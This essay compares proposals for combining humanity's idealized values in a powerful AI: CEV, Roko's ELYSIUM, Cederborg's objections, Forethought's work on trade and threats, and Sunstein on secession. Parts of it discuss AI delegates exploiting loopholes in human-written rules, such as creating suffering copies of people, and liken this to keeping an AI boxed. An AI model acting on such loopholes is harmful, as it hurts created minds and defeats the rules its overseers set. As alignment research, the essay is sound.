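In Arbital's account, people's ability to make trouble also helps determine whom the AI should extrapolate. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving out other mammals. Including them might be a mistake, their extrapolated preferences might be very strange, and the AI will protect these animals anyway if humans would care about them on reflection. But Arbital concedes that similar reasons would support extrapolating only the contributors.

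"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" includes the rest of humanity to avoid a fight over who rules the world. Other mammals do not sponsor the project or allow it to proceed, and they will not get angry about being left out. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe "aren't here to protest and withdraw political support". The physicist Leo Szilard is dead and cannot object, though a supermajority of extrapolated volitions could decide to include him.

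Living people are therefore included partly because they could oppose the project. Young children and uncontacted tribes can't, and Arbital gives other reasons for including them: ignoring powerless living people seems callous, they will be present in the future, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. However, many animals will also be present in the future, so that reason would apply to them too, and the concern about offending relatives is still about leverage, in this case the relatives'.

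This argument fits awkwardly with the case for the veto. Arbital dismisses the worry that the selfish 90% might withdraw their support, because the scenario assumes that they never supported the project or even permitted it. It seems that they therefore have no claim against the veto, even though they deserve a vote because they could withdraw their support.

### Weighting people by what they could gain from defecting

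The Arbital commenter who suggested giving each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect also questioned whether equal weights are the natural starting point. A rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence, a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. The commenter thought none of these was obviously best. The person who replied briefly pointed to the newly added sections on the veto and on whom to include, and admitted that they would probably not satisfy the commenter.

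The veto gives researchers and investors something extra, but too little to satisfy an ambitious one. Suppose the head of a laboratory believes that defecting would bring a 10% chance of controlling the whole future and a 90% chance of getting nothing. If they only want a happy life, and an equal share of the future would give them 99% of the satisfaction of total control, defecting makes no sense. But if they value the future in proportion to how much of it they control, they would accept no less than a 10% share, which is 800 million times an equal share among 8 billion people. Eleven equally confident people with these values would together demand 110% of the future.

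Giving people more when they could gain more by defecting would also encourage them to improve their chances, for instance by racing ahead of everyone else. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* tentatively suggests a commitment to destroy everything rather than hand the future to whoever "sacrificed the commons the hardest". This would leave nothing to gain by racing, but almost nobody would want to carry out the threat.

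A similar argument took place in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, a 2025 essay proposing that AI should serve all sentient beings. One commenter held that membership in CEV depends on whom the builders have to cooperate with, not on moral status. By that reasoning, powerful AI systems might qualify too. Another objected that a real bargain would greatly overrepresent heads of state and employees of AI companies, and knew of no bargain that had ever given everyone in the world equal weight. The first replied that people are most likely to converge on equality, that simple instructions are easier to audit, and that bargaining over anything more complicated could start a race.

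Fear of a race would not be enough to persuade the ambitious laboratory head. Even if racing had an 80% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of control would fall only from 10% to 2%, still 160 million times an equal share. Shared values are more promising. If other people's extrapolated volitions resemble the laboratory head's, a future that everyone shapes equally might seem half as good as one under personal control, which is much better than a 10% chance of that control. Equal weights are therefore most likely to prevent a race when people's extrapolated volitions largely agree, and the contributors would then have little reason to use their veto.

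## Proposals to give each person or group a separate future

An ambitious laboratory head might refuse equal weights because one plan would govern the whole future. If each person had a separate future, people would have less to fight over and no need to threaten to leave, since the arrangement would already keep them apart. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) makes separate futures the normal outcome. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind".

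### A utopia for each person

Under ELYSIUM, each person receives a private world that suits their extrapolated volition. The person's AI delegate, called an Advocate, builds this world. People who want to live together can pool their resources. They can also fill a world with new minds, provided that each new mind would enthusiastically consent to its creation and that nobody tortures it. Other baseline rules forbid people from using their worlds as weapons.

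Arbital's version of CEV needed a contributors' veto to stop a selfish majority from creating artificial people and hurting them. ELYSIUM bans torture from the outset, so it needs no vote on that question.

People would still have to settle how much each gets. Roko thinks most human conflict could become a negotiation over money or general-purpose resources, which is easier than negotiating over how everyone should live. But this negotiation also needs a disagreement point, and the laboratory head might still demand far more than an equal share. One commenter doubted that anyone would bargain, since an aligned AI could give everyone an equal computing budget. That would settle the division once such an AI existed, but the laboratory head could still build a different one.

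### Bob, Steve and OldSteve

In the comments on Roko's post, Cederborg assumed that all the rules work and that every Advocate represents its person perfectly. In his example, Bob wishes nobody harm and would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering. But Bob believes an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist, and he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate wants to punish him.

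Steve lives in his own utopia, where the Advocate can't reach him, but it can create a mind called OldSteve, a version of what Steve would have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically to his creation. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, though no one tortures him. Steve doesn't share OldSteve's belief but regards him as a version of himself. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

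In Cederborg's objection to the parliament, the fanatics needed the heretics' delegates to agree to a punishment. Bob's Advocate can act without anyone's agreement because it acts within Bob's share. Separation therefore removes the bargain that gave the fanatics their leverage, but it also lets each fanatic act alone within their own share.

A new rule could forbid the creation of OldSteve. Cederborg's broader objection is that Steve's only protection is a set of rules written by humans, and the AI is much cleverer than the people who wrote them. Even if people closed every loophole they could find, the AI might find another. Cederborg compares this to keeping an AI in a box, and says that if it must stay inside, people should avoid building one that wants to get out.

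He would instead give Steve a say over which preferences an AI adopts about him, as he had suggested in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. In the ELYSIUM discussion he adds that everyone can have this power without contradiction, because each person can control which preferences an AI adopts about themselves, even though two people who want different things can't both control the same outcome. Roko expected sharing influence over one AI's preferences to cause much more conflict than giving people control of non-overlapping places.

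### Police, ignorance and a right to leave

Roko first replied that hostile Advocates are a problem only if they are far more powerful than the AIs policing them. That reply would be relevant if Bob's Advocate had to break the rules, but creating OldSteve breaks none of the rules Roko had stated. A police AI with a general instruction to prevent cruelty might intervene, though somebody would have to define cruelty first.

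Roko suggested that an AI-assisted negotiation could write the baseline rules when ELYSIUM begins. The rules would then no longer depend on human ingenuity alone. But Cederborg pointed out that they would depend on the negotiation's disagreement point, which could again favour people who want to hurt others.

Roko also expected distance to prevent most hostility, because most conflicts involve people who live near each other and few people pursue a vendetta against someone on another continent. Roko thought police who could read minds would cope if they had only such cases. But vendettas are rare today partly because they take time and effort, which an Advocate could supply. Bob also need not be personally hostile to Steve, or even have heard of him.

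Roko also suggested a "cosmic block", which would let people hide from other utopias except for a few permitted tests, such as a check for torture. Bob's Advocate could not copy Steve if it did not know that he existed. Further questioning by Cederborg revealed that Bob would also have to forget Steve.

Cederborg objected that this would damage many other memories. Bob would lose every conversation about Steve, and might no longer know why he once nearly ended a friendship with someone else. The AI would have to extrapolate the volition of a person with large gaps in his memory. Bob would still believe that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and his Advocate could search for them through their effects on other people, or in the personal details that Advocates exchange when deciding who will live together.

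Roko conceded that Bob might instead create "OldEve", a mind resembling the kind of person he wants to punish. The block might protect the real Steve, but it would not help OldEve. As a possible safeguard, Roko cited Scott Alexander's essay about an Archipelago of self-governing communities, where every child learns about the other communities and how to leave. OldEve would likewise receive an honest education and the chance to opt out.

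This exit right for the inhabitants of someone else's utopia would help anyone who stayed only out of ignorance. But OldSteve is fully informed, and the right would not protect him because his maker can design him to refuse every offer to leave.

Milder cases are also difficult. Roko expects most people to want a utopia full of others who rank below them. In one example, a man lives in a volcano lair with companions who agree to be there but could have better lives elsewhere. A ban on creating such companions would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. Roko tentatively prefers informed consent, with tests of how much of a being's existence is miserable.

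### Destroying resources to stop someone else

For the disputes that remained, Roko proposed a kind of simulated war. If one person spent resources on a computation, anyone else could stop it by surrendering the same amount, and the system would destroy both amounts. Someone appalled by another utopia could act against it without trying to destroy ELYSIUM itself. Both sides would lose resources, so they would have good reason to negotiate.

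Both sides lose the same amount of resources, but the loss may matter much more to one of them. Suppose 19 people have 100 units each, and ten of them hate the other nine. The ten could surrender 90 units each to destroy all 900 of the nine's units. The nine would die if their lives depended on those computations. Each of the ten would still have 10 units, and if that were enough for the life they wanted, they would lose nothing they cared about.

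Cederborg outlines this example and gives a larger one. If everyone has an equal share, a 55% majority can surrender 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45%, and keep the remaining 10%. People with modest needs have the most leverage under this rule, because they lose least when a dispute destroys resources. They can also demand that others change how they live, and destroy the resources of anyone who refuses.

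Roko responded by proposing a ban on threats, much as countries ban protection rackets, with penalties far larger than anything a person could gain by making one. Mutually destructive protest would remain legal, like civil disobedience. But Cederborg's attackers, like the fanatics in the parliament, sincerely would rather destroy people who refuse to obey than leave them alone, so a ban on threats would only make them attack without making demands first.

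Roko also argued that a majority this hostile would prevent anyone from building a version of ELYSIUM that protected the minority. Cederborg replied that people living before such an AI exists are not as coordinated or well informed as their Advocates would be. Cederborg added that people who would hurt others when it has no downside for them may not take serious risks for the chance to do so.

Cederborg has the stronger argument here. The rule could keep the nine alive by protecting a minimum amount of each person's resources from destruction, but Bob could still run OldSteve on his own protected resources. Roko admitted having no fully satisfactory answer and thought the more likely problem was haggling over what rights people would have in one another's utopias.

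### Trading shares

Separate shares can also be a starting point for trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider one group that wants a familiar kind of utopia and another that wants as much total happiness as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, each would get nearly everything it wanted.

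Suppose there are 100 galaxies besides the Milky Way. The local group cares only about the Milky Way and scores the whole of it at 100 points. The expansionists score every galaxy, including the Milky Way, at 1 point. Each group starts with a share of every galaxy equal to its share of the total.

| Starting shares, local group and expansionists | Scores before trade | Scores after trade |
|---|---|---|
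| 50% and 50% | 50 and 50.5 | 100 and 100 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 and 1.01 | 100 and 100 |

Even if the expansionists start with only 1% of the resources, they can get almost everything, because the local group gives up only galaxies it does not value. Groups could also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Forethought expects very capable AI to make such trades easier by enforcing contracts reliably and finding good deals with little effort.

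The gains mostly disappear if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes. A group with 1% of the galaxies then gets only about 1% of what it wants. Similar values can make this worse, because two groups that care about worship but favour different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Some goals fit together better. If one group wants blissful minds and the other wants wise ones, they could create minds that are both. If each group considers this mixture 90% as good as its own ideal, combining their equal shares raises each group's result from 50% of its best possible outcome to 90%.

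Great wealth may make trade harder, because the group with local preferences may also want distant galaxies once it has everything it could want at home. People might collect galaxies like stamps, or fill them with shrines to themselves. In a short summary of the essay, Will MacAskill nevertheless calls trade between groups the most likely route to a near-best future. He estimates that the average future in which humanity survives achieves only 5–10% of the best feasible value.

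### Producing what others find terrible

A group can gain as much from the ability to harm something another group cares about as from the ability to produce something that group wants. In Forethought's example, Alice does not care whether anyone mistreats animals, but Bob cares a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Even if he does and she harms no animals, he is worse off than if she had never existed.

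Suppose Alice and Bob each have 50 units of resources. Bob gets one point for each unit he has and loses ten for each unit Alice spends on mistreating animals. If she binds herself to spend 10 units this way unless he gives her some of his, refusing leaves him with 50 − 100 = −50 points. He would do better to give her 40 units and keep 10. If both treated the outcome of the carried-out threat as their disagreement point, Nash's rule would give Alice 95 units and Bob 5.

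The threat is credible only if Alice is bound to carry it out. Will MacAskill notes that groups may be able to make binding commitments or change their own preferences. The technology that makes trade safe by ensuring that people keep their contracts could therefore also make threats credible. Alice can also carry out her threat without entering Bob's territory.

If a target refuses and the threatener follows through, the harm may outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose 1% of resources go to carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. The threats then do 100 points of harm, while the other 99% of resources produce 99 points of good.

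A factor of 100 may be too high. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that moral uncertainty should lead people to give suffering and other bads 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If goods and bads take equal resources to produce, threats would cancel out all the good by using 20% of resources at a weight of 4, or about 9% at a weight of 10. If bads take far fewer resources to produce, a smaller percentage would be enough.

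Some moral views are especially sensitive to carried-out threats because they cap how much good can count before subtracting the bad. Suppose a future contains 1,000 points of good and 150 of bad, and the cap is 100. Subtracting the bad first would leave 850, so the future would still reach the cap. Capping the good first leaves only 100 points, so the future scores −50. Forethought concludes that if threats consume even a small but meaningful part of future resources, a mostly great future is likely only on views that subtract the bad before applying the cap and do not weigh bads very heavily.

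A threat can succeed without anyone carrying it out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. The separate futures, taken together, might then contain little deliberate harm but also little of what the more scrupulous groups wanted.

Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth considerable effort, even if prevention has serious drawbacks. A legal system might forbid them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure all the groups would accept it or that it would last. Those who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose it. A court would also have to distinguish Alice from a farmer who keeps animals in poor conditions to save money. Both might accept Bob's payment to stop, but the farmer would have mistreated the animals even if Bob did not exist.

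The essay's references also include Tobias Baumann's 2018 work on surrogate goals. Bob adopts an additional goal, such as preventing anyone from making a certain harmless object, and cares about it enough that Alice threatens to make the object instead of threatening to make animals suffer. No animals suffer if she carries out the new threat. But Bob may still lose his resources, because the surrogate goal changes what Alice threatens without reducing how much he would give up to stop her.

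Little public research exists on these problems, partly because describing a threat can make it more likely. Neither Moorhouse nor MacAskill had closely studied how to prevent such threats.

### Which values can be satisfied separately

Giving people separate futures works best when they care mainly about their own lives and surroundings and would be satisfied with a limited share. It works less well the more their wishes extend to other people's shares.

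| What someone wants | What a separate share provides |
|---|---|
| A long and happy life among willing friends | Nearly everything |
| Unspoiled nature on Earth | Everything, if their share includes Earth |
| As many happy minds as possible | An amount proportional to the share |
| More monuments than a rival | Success only if the rival builds fewer |
| No slavery anywhere | Freedom for those within the share |
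| Punishment for heretics everywhere | Punishment of heretics within the share, if the rules permit it |

Roko accepts that some people have preferences about the whole universe, but thinks these matter less in practice than wanting "your own volcano lair all to yourself". That may be true of how most people spend their time today, but it is less certain after extrapolation, since people who have considered more arguments may care more about distant suffering. Even a small minority with such preferences can cause serious trouble if its members need few resources for themselves and can spend the rest on interfering with others.

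The opponent of slavery and the persecutor of heretics both want to control what happens in others' shares. A strict rule against interference would stop the persecutor, but it would also stop anyone from rescuing enslaved minds. Separation therefore doesn't remove the need to agree on which acts are wrong everywhere, and ELYSIUM's ban on torture is already part of such an agreement.

The opponent of slavery could instead pay others to free their artificial minds. Forethought points out that a small group concerned about digital minds could considerably improve those minds' lives if better treatment cost their owners little. If it costs an owner 1 unit and the group offers 2, both gain. But the offer gives an owner who would have treated the minds well anyway a reason to pretend otherwise, and someone with no plans to create such minds might threaten to create them to collect the payment.

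Majority rule across all the shares would cause a different problem. Forethought warns that a majority might ban something it has little interest in but a minority values highly. Will MacAskill compares this to most rich countries' ban on psychedelic drugs, which someone who values pleasure above all might consider some of the best things money can buy. Letting each group make its own rules would avoid this, but it would let Bob decide what counts as acceptable treatment for OldSteve.

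## Which parts of the argument against secession carry over to idealized values

Even people with separate futures need common rules about what nobody may do in any of them, and some will want to leave if they dislike those rules. Sunstein advised the founders of countries not to include a right to secede in their constitutions. No published work appears to apply his argument to the aggregation of idealized values, so any comparison between the two is inference. Each premise also has to be compared separately, because Sunstein relied on several claims about regions, politicians and voters, and a simulated delegate resembles a regional politician only in some ways.

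### Spending to make leaving credible

Sunstein held that everyone gains if everyone gives up the right to leave. To see when that is true, take the three equal groups dividing 120 units, each of which receives 40 when none can get anything alone. Suppose each group can now spend 5 units so that it would get 30 by leaving instead of 0. A region might spend them on border posts and a central bank, while a group that expects an AI to combine its values with everyone else's might spend them on a rival laboratory.

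Under the rule that subtracts the payoff from leaving, if only one group pays, it receives 60 and keeps 55. The table shows what one group keeps in each case.

| How many of the other two groups pay | This group keeps, if it doesn't pay | This group keeps, if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 55 |
| One | 30 | 45 |
| Both | 20 | 35 |

Spending 5 units on an alternative leaves a group 15 units better off, whatever the others do. All three groups therefore do it, their alternatives cancel out, and each keeps 35 units instead of 40. This is Sunstein's prisoners' dilemma, and a rule that stopped all three would leave each 5 units better off. The waste could be much greater, because each group would obtain an alternative as long as it took fewer than 20 units. If it took 19, the groups would use up 57 of their 120 units and keep 21 each. But if only one group could obtain an alternative, it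 would lose 15 units by giving up the chance, and would oppose the waiver.

A group could do equally well by making its departure harmful to the others. Suppose it used the 5 units to secure a way of leaving that gained it nothing but lowered each other group's payoff by 30. The fallback payoffs would be 0, −30 and −30, and Nash's rule would again give the three groups 60, 30 and 30.

Under the floor rule, neither purchase is worthwhile. An equal division already gives each group more than it could get by leaving, so a group that spent 5 units would gain nothing. A group would spend them only on an alternative worth more than 45.

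Economists have studied the same problem where the spending is on weapons. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) consider parties that can pay to improve their threats, which leaves less to share. They find that when the parties are alike, they all do best under the equal sacrifice solution, the rule that gives threats the least influence. Under this rule, each side falls short of the most it could have hoped for by the same amount. They conclude that norms against threats can reduce the costs of conflict, even when those norms look like mere rhetoric.

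*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade between the two sides. Under Nash's rule, they always arm. If they have a lot to gain from trade, they can go unarmed under at least one of the other rules, but if they have little to gain, they arm under every rule the paper considers.

This part of Sunstein's argument therefore carries over to any design that takes the delegates' fallbacks from the real world and subtracts them. The designer of a simulation can escape the dilemma more easily than the founders of a country. A region that signs away its right to leave still has its land and police and may leave anyway, whereas a delegate has only the fallback that the designer gives it. If that fallback doesn't depend on what the delegate's group has built outside the simulation, the group gains no influence in the simulated talks by building a rival laboratory, though it can still use the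 laboratory to obstruct the project before launch.

Threats might still matter without any actual negotiation. Treutlein's distant agents never communicate, so none of them can announce a threat, and Treutlein thinks coercion should be irrelevant to them. But they choose a compromise by working out what bargaining would have produced, and the threats they could have made while bargaining might affect that result. An AI that calculated the Nash solution without simulating the debate would be in a similar position.

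### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

A mutual waiver appeals most to founders who don't yet know which of them will have a good alternative. Arbital gives a similar reason for agreeing on CEV early. In its example, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But they could agree to give the AI the rules of probability and a preference for simple explanations, and let it find the answer. They can agree on this more easily before the AI has an answer. Likewise, Alice can't easily persuade strangers that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, because they don't know whose would turn out closer to their own.

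Arbital suggests that people set up commitments or checks now so that whoever later builds the AI sticks to the agreement. It also recommends CEV as the target for a second AI, after a first, more limited one has done a task that removes the immediate danger.

People may not know what they would want on reflection, but they know how much power they have. The head of a laboratory, for example, knows who will end up controlling it. The gap between the two AIs makes this worse, since whoever controls the first will have by far the best alternative to any agreement about the second. Their bargaining position would be like that of a region that struck oil just before a constitutional convention.

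One commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* expected the builders of such systems to prefer their own goals to everyone's. Cederborg hoped the commenter was right that designs like CEV were unlikely, but thought it unsafe to assume so, because an AI that follows instructions doesn't stop anyone from later building one that acts on humanity's combined wishes. Anyone willing to waive their leverage would have to do so before the first AI works.

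### Would better reasoners hold out?

Sunstein wanted legislators to argue about a tobacco tax on its merits, and feared that talk of leaving would crowd out the argument. This worry applies less to a parliament of delegates, because extrapolation takes each person through the arguments before the delegates meet. The delegates are there to trade, and can't be talked out of what their constituents want.

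Trading across unrelated subjects also looks different when the values are idealized. Sunstein objected to a deal in which a tobacco region wins a railway, but Arbital's vegan protects animals in much the same way, by giving up influence over other things. Arbital considers whether the vegan should have to give anything up for this protection, and finds it reasonable because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to the vegan over anyone else. A rule that kept every subject separate would block both deals.

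It is harder to say whether delegates would hold out for better terms, but knowing more removes some of the reasons that bargaining fails. In Anesi's model, a country breaks up because the minority's leader doesn't know what the minority would lose by leaving. Critch imagines a negotiator who trades some control over a shared machine for information that improves her beliefs. Delegates who all know what the AI knows would have no secrets to hide or trade, and would recognize a bluff.

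People would also find it harder to lie about what they want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that optimizing combined preferences is incentive incompatible, meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. An AI that could work out a person's volition directly would not depend on reports, though the person might still try to change what they want before the AI worked it out.

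Commitments are more effective when others can verify them. Suppose two delegates are dividing 100 units and can read each other's policies. If one has bound itself to refuse anything below 60, it doesn't have to convince the other of its resolve, and the other must choose between 40 and nothing.

If the other delegate thinks 50 is fair, it could adopt a policy of accepting an offer of 40 slightly less than five times in six. An opponent that tried to keep 60 would then get slightly less than 50 on average, so it would gain nothing by making the low offer. In the comments on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online essay about such policies, one reader doubted that they improve on flatly refusing anything below half. The reader argued that an overoptimistic opponent might gamble on the low offer, and that "whoever commits first, effectively moves last, and has the advantage", so an opponent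 that has already fixed its policy can ignore anyone else's.

In a simulation, the designer decides who can commit first, or whether anyone can commit at all. If both delegates can commit at the same time and each insists on 60, neither gets anything. The definition of extrapolation doesn't prevent this. Extrapolation adds knowledge, arguments and self-understanding, which all help someone who wants to bargain hard.

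Some people might decide on reflection that holding out is unfair, and their delegates would have to respect that. Those delegates would then do worse than the delegates of people who saw nothing wrong with holding out. Sunstein's fear of opportunism therefore applies to idealized values better than his hope for principled argument does, unless extrapolation leads nearly everyone to consider holding out unfair.

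### Anger, haste and long-term plans

Sunstein's claim that a right to leave inflames ethnic and factional feeling is the part of his argument that applies least to idealized values. Someone who has considered every argument would not vote to leave out of anger over one lost vote, and would have no reason to change their mind during a waiting period. Much of the bitterness in ordinary politics may also depend on false beliefs about the other side, which idealization would correct.

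People could still disagree after calm reflection, though. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* defends the extrapolated wishes of people others consider evil, but accepts that humans may diverge radically as they reflect and change themselves. Extrapolation could then replace many heated disputes with a smaller number that no argument can settle.

One reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* guessed that idealized values would not include sincere hostility, on the grounds that people who advocate eternal torture are confused. Cederborg replied that the parliament would reward hostility in any population, religious or not.

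The same reader offered a second reason for optimism. In creatures that evolved, the worst suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness, but people might design future minds in which the two are about equal. If hell were only as bad as the good outcome is good, 1% of fanatics would leave everyone else with a fallback of

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98

instead of Yudkowsky's −0.01. The reader was not very confident of either point. The second also gives little comfort to people who are alive now, since they have the minds that evolution gave them.

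Sunstein's psychological argument against secession applies unchanged before launch, when the people deciding whether to support a project are tired, frightened and short of time. Ordinary anger does affect these negotiators. A government that feels humiliated might walk out of talks even when continuing them would fit its citizens' extrapolated volitions.

His point about planning also applies after launch. In Forethought's example, one group gives up distant galaxies in return for the whole Milky Way. If the other group could later withdraw and take back its half of the Milky Way, the first group would hesitate to build anything there that it couldn't accept losing. A permanent right to leave makes every trade provisional, which is a reason to limit departures or fix their terms in advance if the design depends on trade.

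### What remains once the AI acts

Sunstein can recommend a constitution without a right to secede partly because a region still has other ways to leave if everything goes wrong. It can negotiate a separation, as Norway did, or revolt. A very powerful AI could foresee and prevent a revolt, and it would not need to negotiate with people whose cooperation it could do without.

Suppose a right to leave keeps all three groups safe but leads each to spend 5 units on its alternatives, leaving it with 35. Without the right, each group keeps 40 unless the other two turn on it. Whether waiving the right is worthwhile then depends on how likely two groups are to turn on the third and what would happen to the third if they did.

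| What happens to a group that the others turn on | What it ends up with | The waiver is worthwhile if the chance of this is below |
|---|---|---|
| It loses everything, then recovers half by revolting | 20 | 25% |
| It loses everything for good | 0 | 12.5% |
| It loses everything and the AI punishes it too | −360 | 1.25% |

The last figure is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. As the possible loss grows, the benefit of the waiver stays at 5 units, so the group needs more assurance before it gives up the right.

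A designer could try to replace revolt with other protections. One example is Yudkowsky's escape hatch, which lets humanity's extrapolated volitions reject the whole arrangement after the AI has begun to act. A point in Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* weakens this protection. If an AI extrapolates one person badly, that person already exists and can object, but humanity as a whole has no single view until somebody chooses a way to combine its members' wishes, so it can't object to a bad choice. The escape hatch therefore has to rely on some rule for combining wishes, and if that is the rule that went wrong, it may give the wrong answer again. Fanatics with enough leverage to take over the future could presumably also use it to block the escape hatch.

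Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. In his example, a person named Gregg might want a computer to run his mind and prefer that none of his cells survive. An AI that carried out this wish would have understood him correctly, but the outcome would be very bad for his cells. Similarly, an AI could correctly do what a group wants and be terrible for one of its members. The analogy is imperfect because cells have no wishes, but it shows why aggregating members' values accurately is no substitute for giving them a way to leave.

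Someone like Yudkowsky's Last Judge could also check the result before launch. Arbital tentatively suggests putting this person in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict and can't adjust the outcome to suit themselves. But this check happens only once, whereas an oppressed region can revolt forty years after the founding.

A right to leave might work better under an AI than it has in countries. Ethiopia's clause depended on the federal government to organize a referendum that it had strong reason to prevent. An AI that reliably followed its design would let people leave if it were designed to. But leaving would protect people only if what they care about left with them. As Cederborg points out, an AI that wanted to hurt Steve could harm whatever he cares about, and if he cares about people who stayed behind, his leaving doesn't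 make them safe.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid giving one system so much to decide. They want many AI systems, each following standards for its role negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Someone who disliked how one system behaved could use another, go to court or campaign for different standards, so Sunstein's alternatives to secession would remain. The negotiations over standards would still need an assumption about what happens if they fail, and the owners of the most useful systems would have the least to fear if they did. But a mistake in any one agreement would be easier to correct.

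### Groups that would not join

The case for a right to leave rests on getting parties to join, as well as on what might go wrong later. In the federation that Leventoglu and colleagues modeled, a weak state may refuse to join unless it can leave without losing much. They see the same logic in the founding of Burma, where the Burman majority made up about two thirds of the population. The council that represented the smaller hill peoples would join a federation only with equal rights, full control of its internal affairs and a right to secede.

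Leventoglu and colleagues also explain why the world contains so few federations like this. A territory may doubt that the others would ever let it go, or it may expect its ties to them to grow so deep that leaving would be too harmful. A federation that needs a believable exit right to form may then never form. Most existing federations could manage without an exit right, and many of those began when a conqueror found it easier to grant some autonomy than to rule directly. Their existence therefore doesn't show that such a right is unnecessary.

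Governments and communities might likewise distrust any promise about an AI system they could never leave, and refuse to support the project building it. Only projects that didn't need their support would then go ahead.

The model also assumes that a union without State 2 would produce nothing extra, which is why State 1 offers State 2 better terms. That assumption may not hold here. A country with advanced chip factories has similar leverage over an AI project because it can hold the project up by refusing to take part. A poor farming community doesn't, because the builders can finish the AI without its help and the AI will affect it regardless. The bargaining argument for an exit right therefore helps those who have something to withhold, who are seldom the weakest. The case for giving the farmers an exit right has to rest on the moral claim that nobody should impose an irreversible arrangement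 on people who never agreed to it.

Strong parties have a different alternative to a deal, which is force. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argued that any deal has to look better to them than using it. A powerful government might decide that its best option is to kill the minority that strongly disagrees with it and negotiate with everyone else. The weaker the other parties are, the less they can ask for before a strong party prefers force. Power also shifts during long negotiations, so a party may stall until it is stronger, or sign a deal it intends to break.

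Cederborg replied that the parliamentary version of CEV would probably fail this test because hardly any government or company would agree to it now that people know it gives extra power to those who want to hurt others. The reader who doubted that fanatics would still be fanatics after extrapolation warned that leaving people out also makes agreement harder, and might even start a war over what the AI should aim at. But that reader thought fanatics were unpopular enough for a project to exclude them safely.

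The weak state's problem could disappear after launch. State 2 needed an exit right because State 1 could not commit to a fair division, but a reliable AI could enforce one. The three groups could agree that none would ever receive less than 30, and no later majority could break the agreement. This floor would protect each group as an exit right would, without anybody having to leave. Both protections depend on the AI being reliable, so a group that doubts it has as much reason to doubt the exit right as the floor.

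### Comparing the designs

The table shows how six designs handle strategic threats, the leverage people gain from sincerely wanting to hurt others, and the protection of weak minorities.

| Design | Stops strategic threats? | Stops leverage from sincere hostility? | Protects weak minorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit right, and the majority decides | Yes, if the threat is to leave | For small groups, but a hostile majority doesn't need leverage | No |
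| Equal disagreement payoffs for all | Yes, if no group can alter them | Only if the fallback contains no harm | Yes, against anything worse than the fallback |
| Floors | Yes, unless leaving is worth more than the agreed share | Partly | Yes, down to the floor |
| Costly or delayed exit | Some of them | No | Less than free exit does |
| Strategic reasoning deleted | Yes, where the AI can tell strategy from values | No | No |
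| Protected personal preferences | Yes, if the threat is to hurt someone; no, if it is to leave | Mostly, except through newly created minds | Against hostility, but not against poverty |

Equal payoffs when talks fail are hard to arrange. A lottery that lets one person decide everything gives everybody an equal chance, but the fallback it produces is much worse for the heretics than for the fanatics. If the AI instead does nothing when talks fail, nobody gains by wanting to do more harm, but payoffs still differ because people's lives without the AI are very different. Suppose one of the three groups could live on 30 units without the AI while the other two would be destitute. Nash's rule would give the first group 60 units and the others 30 each. A group could get the same division by paying for a rival laboratory, but here it doesn't have to pay anything. To make the payoffs equal, a designer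 has to guarantee each group an equal share if talks fail and prevent anyone from using that share to hurt others.

Floors leave some room for sincere hostility, whether they guarantee resources or a level of satisfaction. If they guarantee resources, Bob can still use his to torment a copy of Steve. If they guarantee satisfaction, a resentful man can complain that other people's happiness has pushed him below his floor, and the AI would have to compensate him.

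A costly exit discourages those who have little to gain by leaving. It doesn't discourage a fanatic who would gladly bear the cost, and it may stop a poor group that urgently needs to leave. Removing strategic thoughts doesn't change the fanatic's wishes either, because his threat to leave was sincere.

Protecting people's say over preferences that concern them would suit nearly everyone, but not someone like Cederborg's hypothetical Jeff, who would give up almost anything to make others suffer.

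Some of these designs work better together. Suppose two of the groups despise the third and can outvote it. With no exit right or other protection, they could take 60 units each, leave the third with nothing and have the AI punish it. Protecting personal preferences would stop the punishment, but the third group would still have nothing. Adding a floor of 30 units per group would guarantee it 30 and leave the other two with 45 each. If all three had to agree and had the same harmless fallback, each would receive 40, but any one of them could block the whole arrangement.

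The majority would lose 15 units per group by accepting the floor, and another 5 by accepting a unanimity rule. A majority that already controlled the project would have no selfish reason to accept either. The groups might accept both before any majority had control, if each thought it could turn out to be the one the others despised. A group with an equal chance of being any of the three could expect an average of 40 units under all of these rules, so even a slight dislike of risk, or any fear of punishment, would favour the protections.
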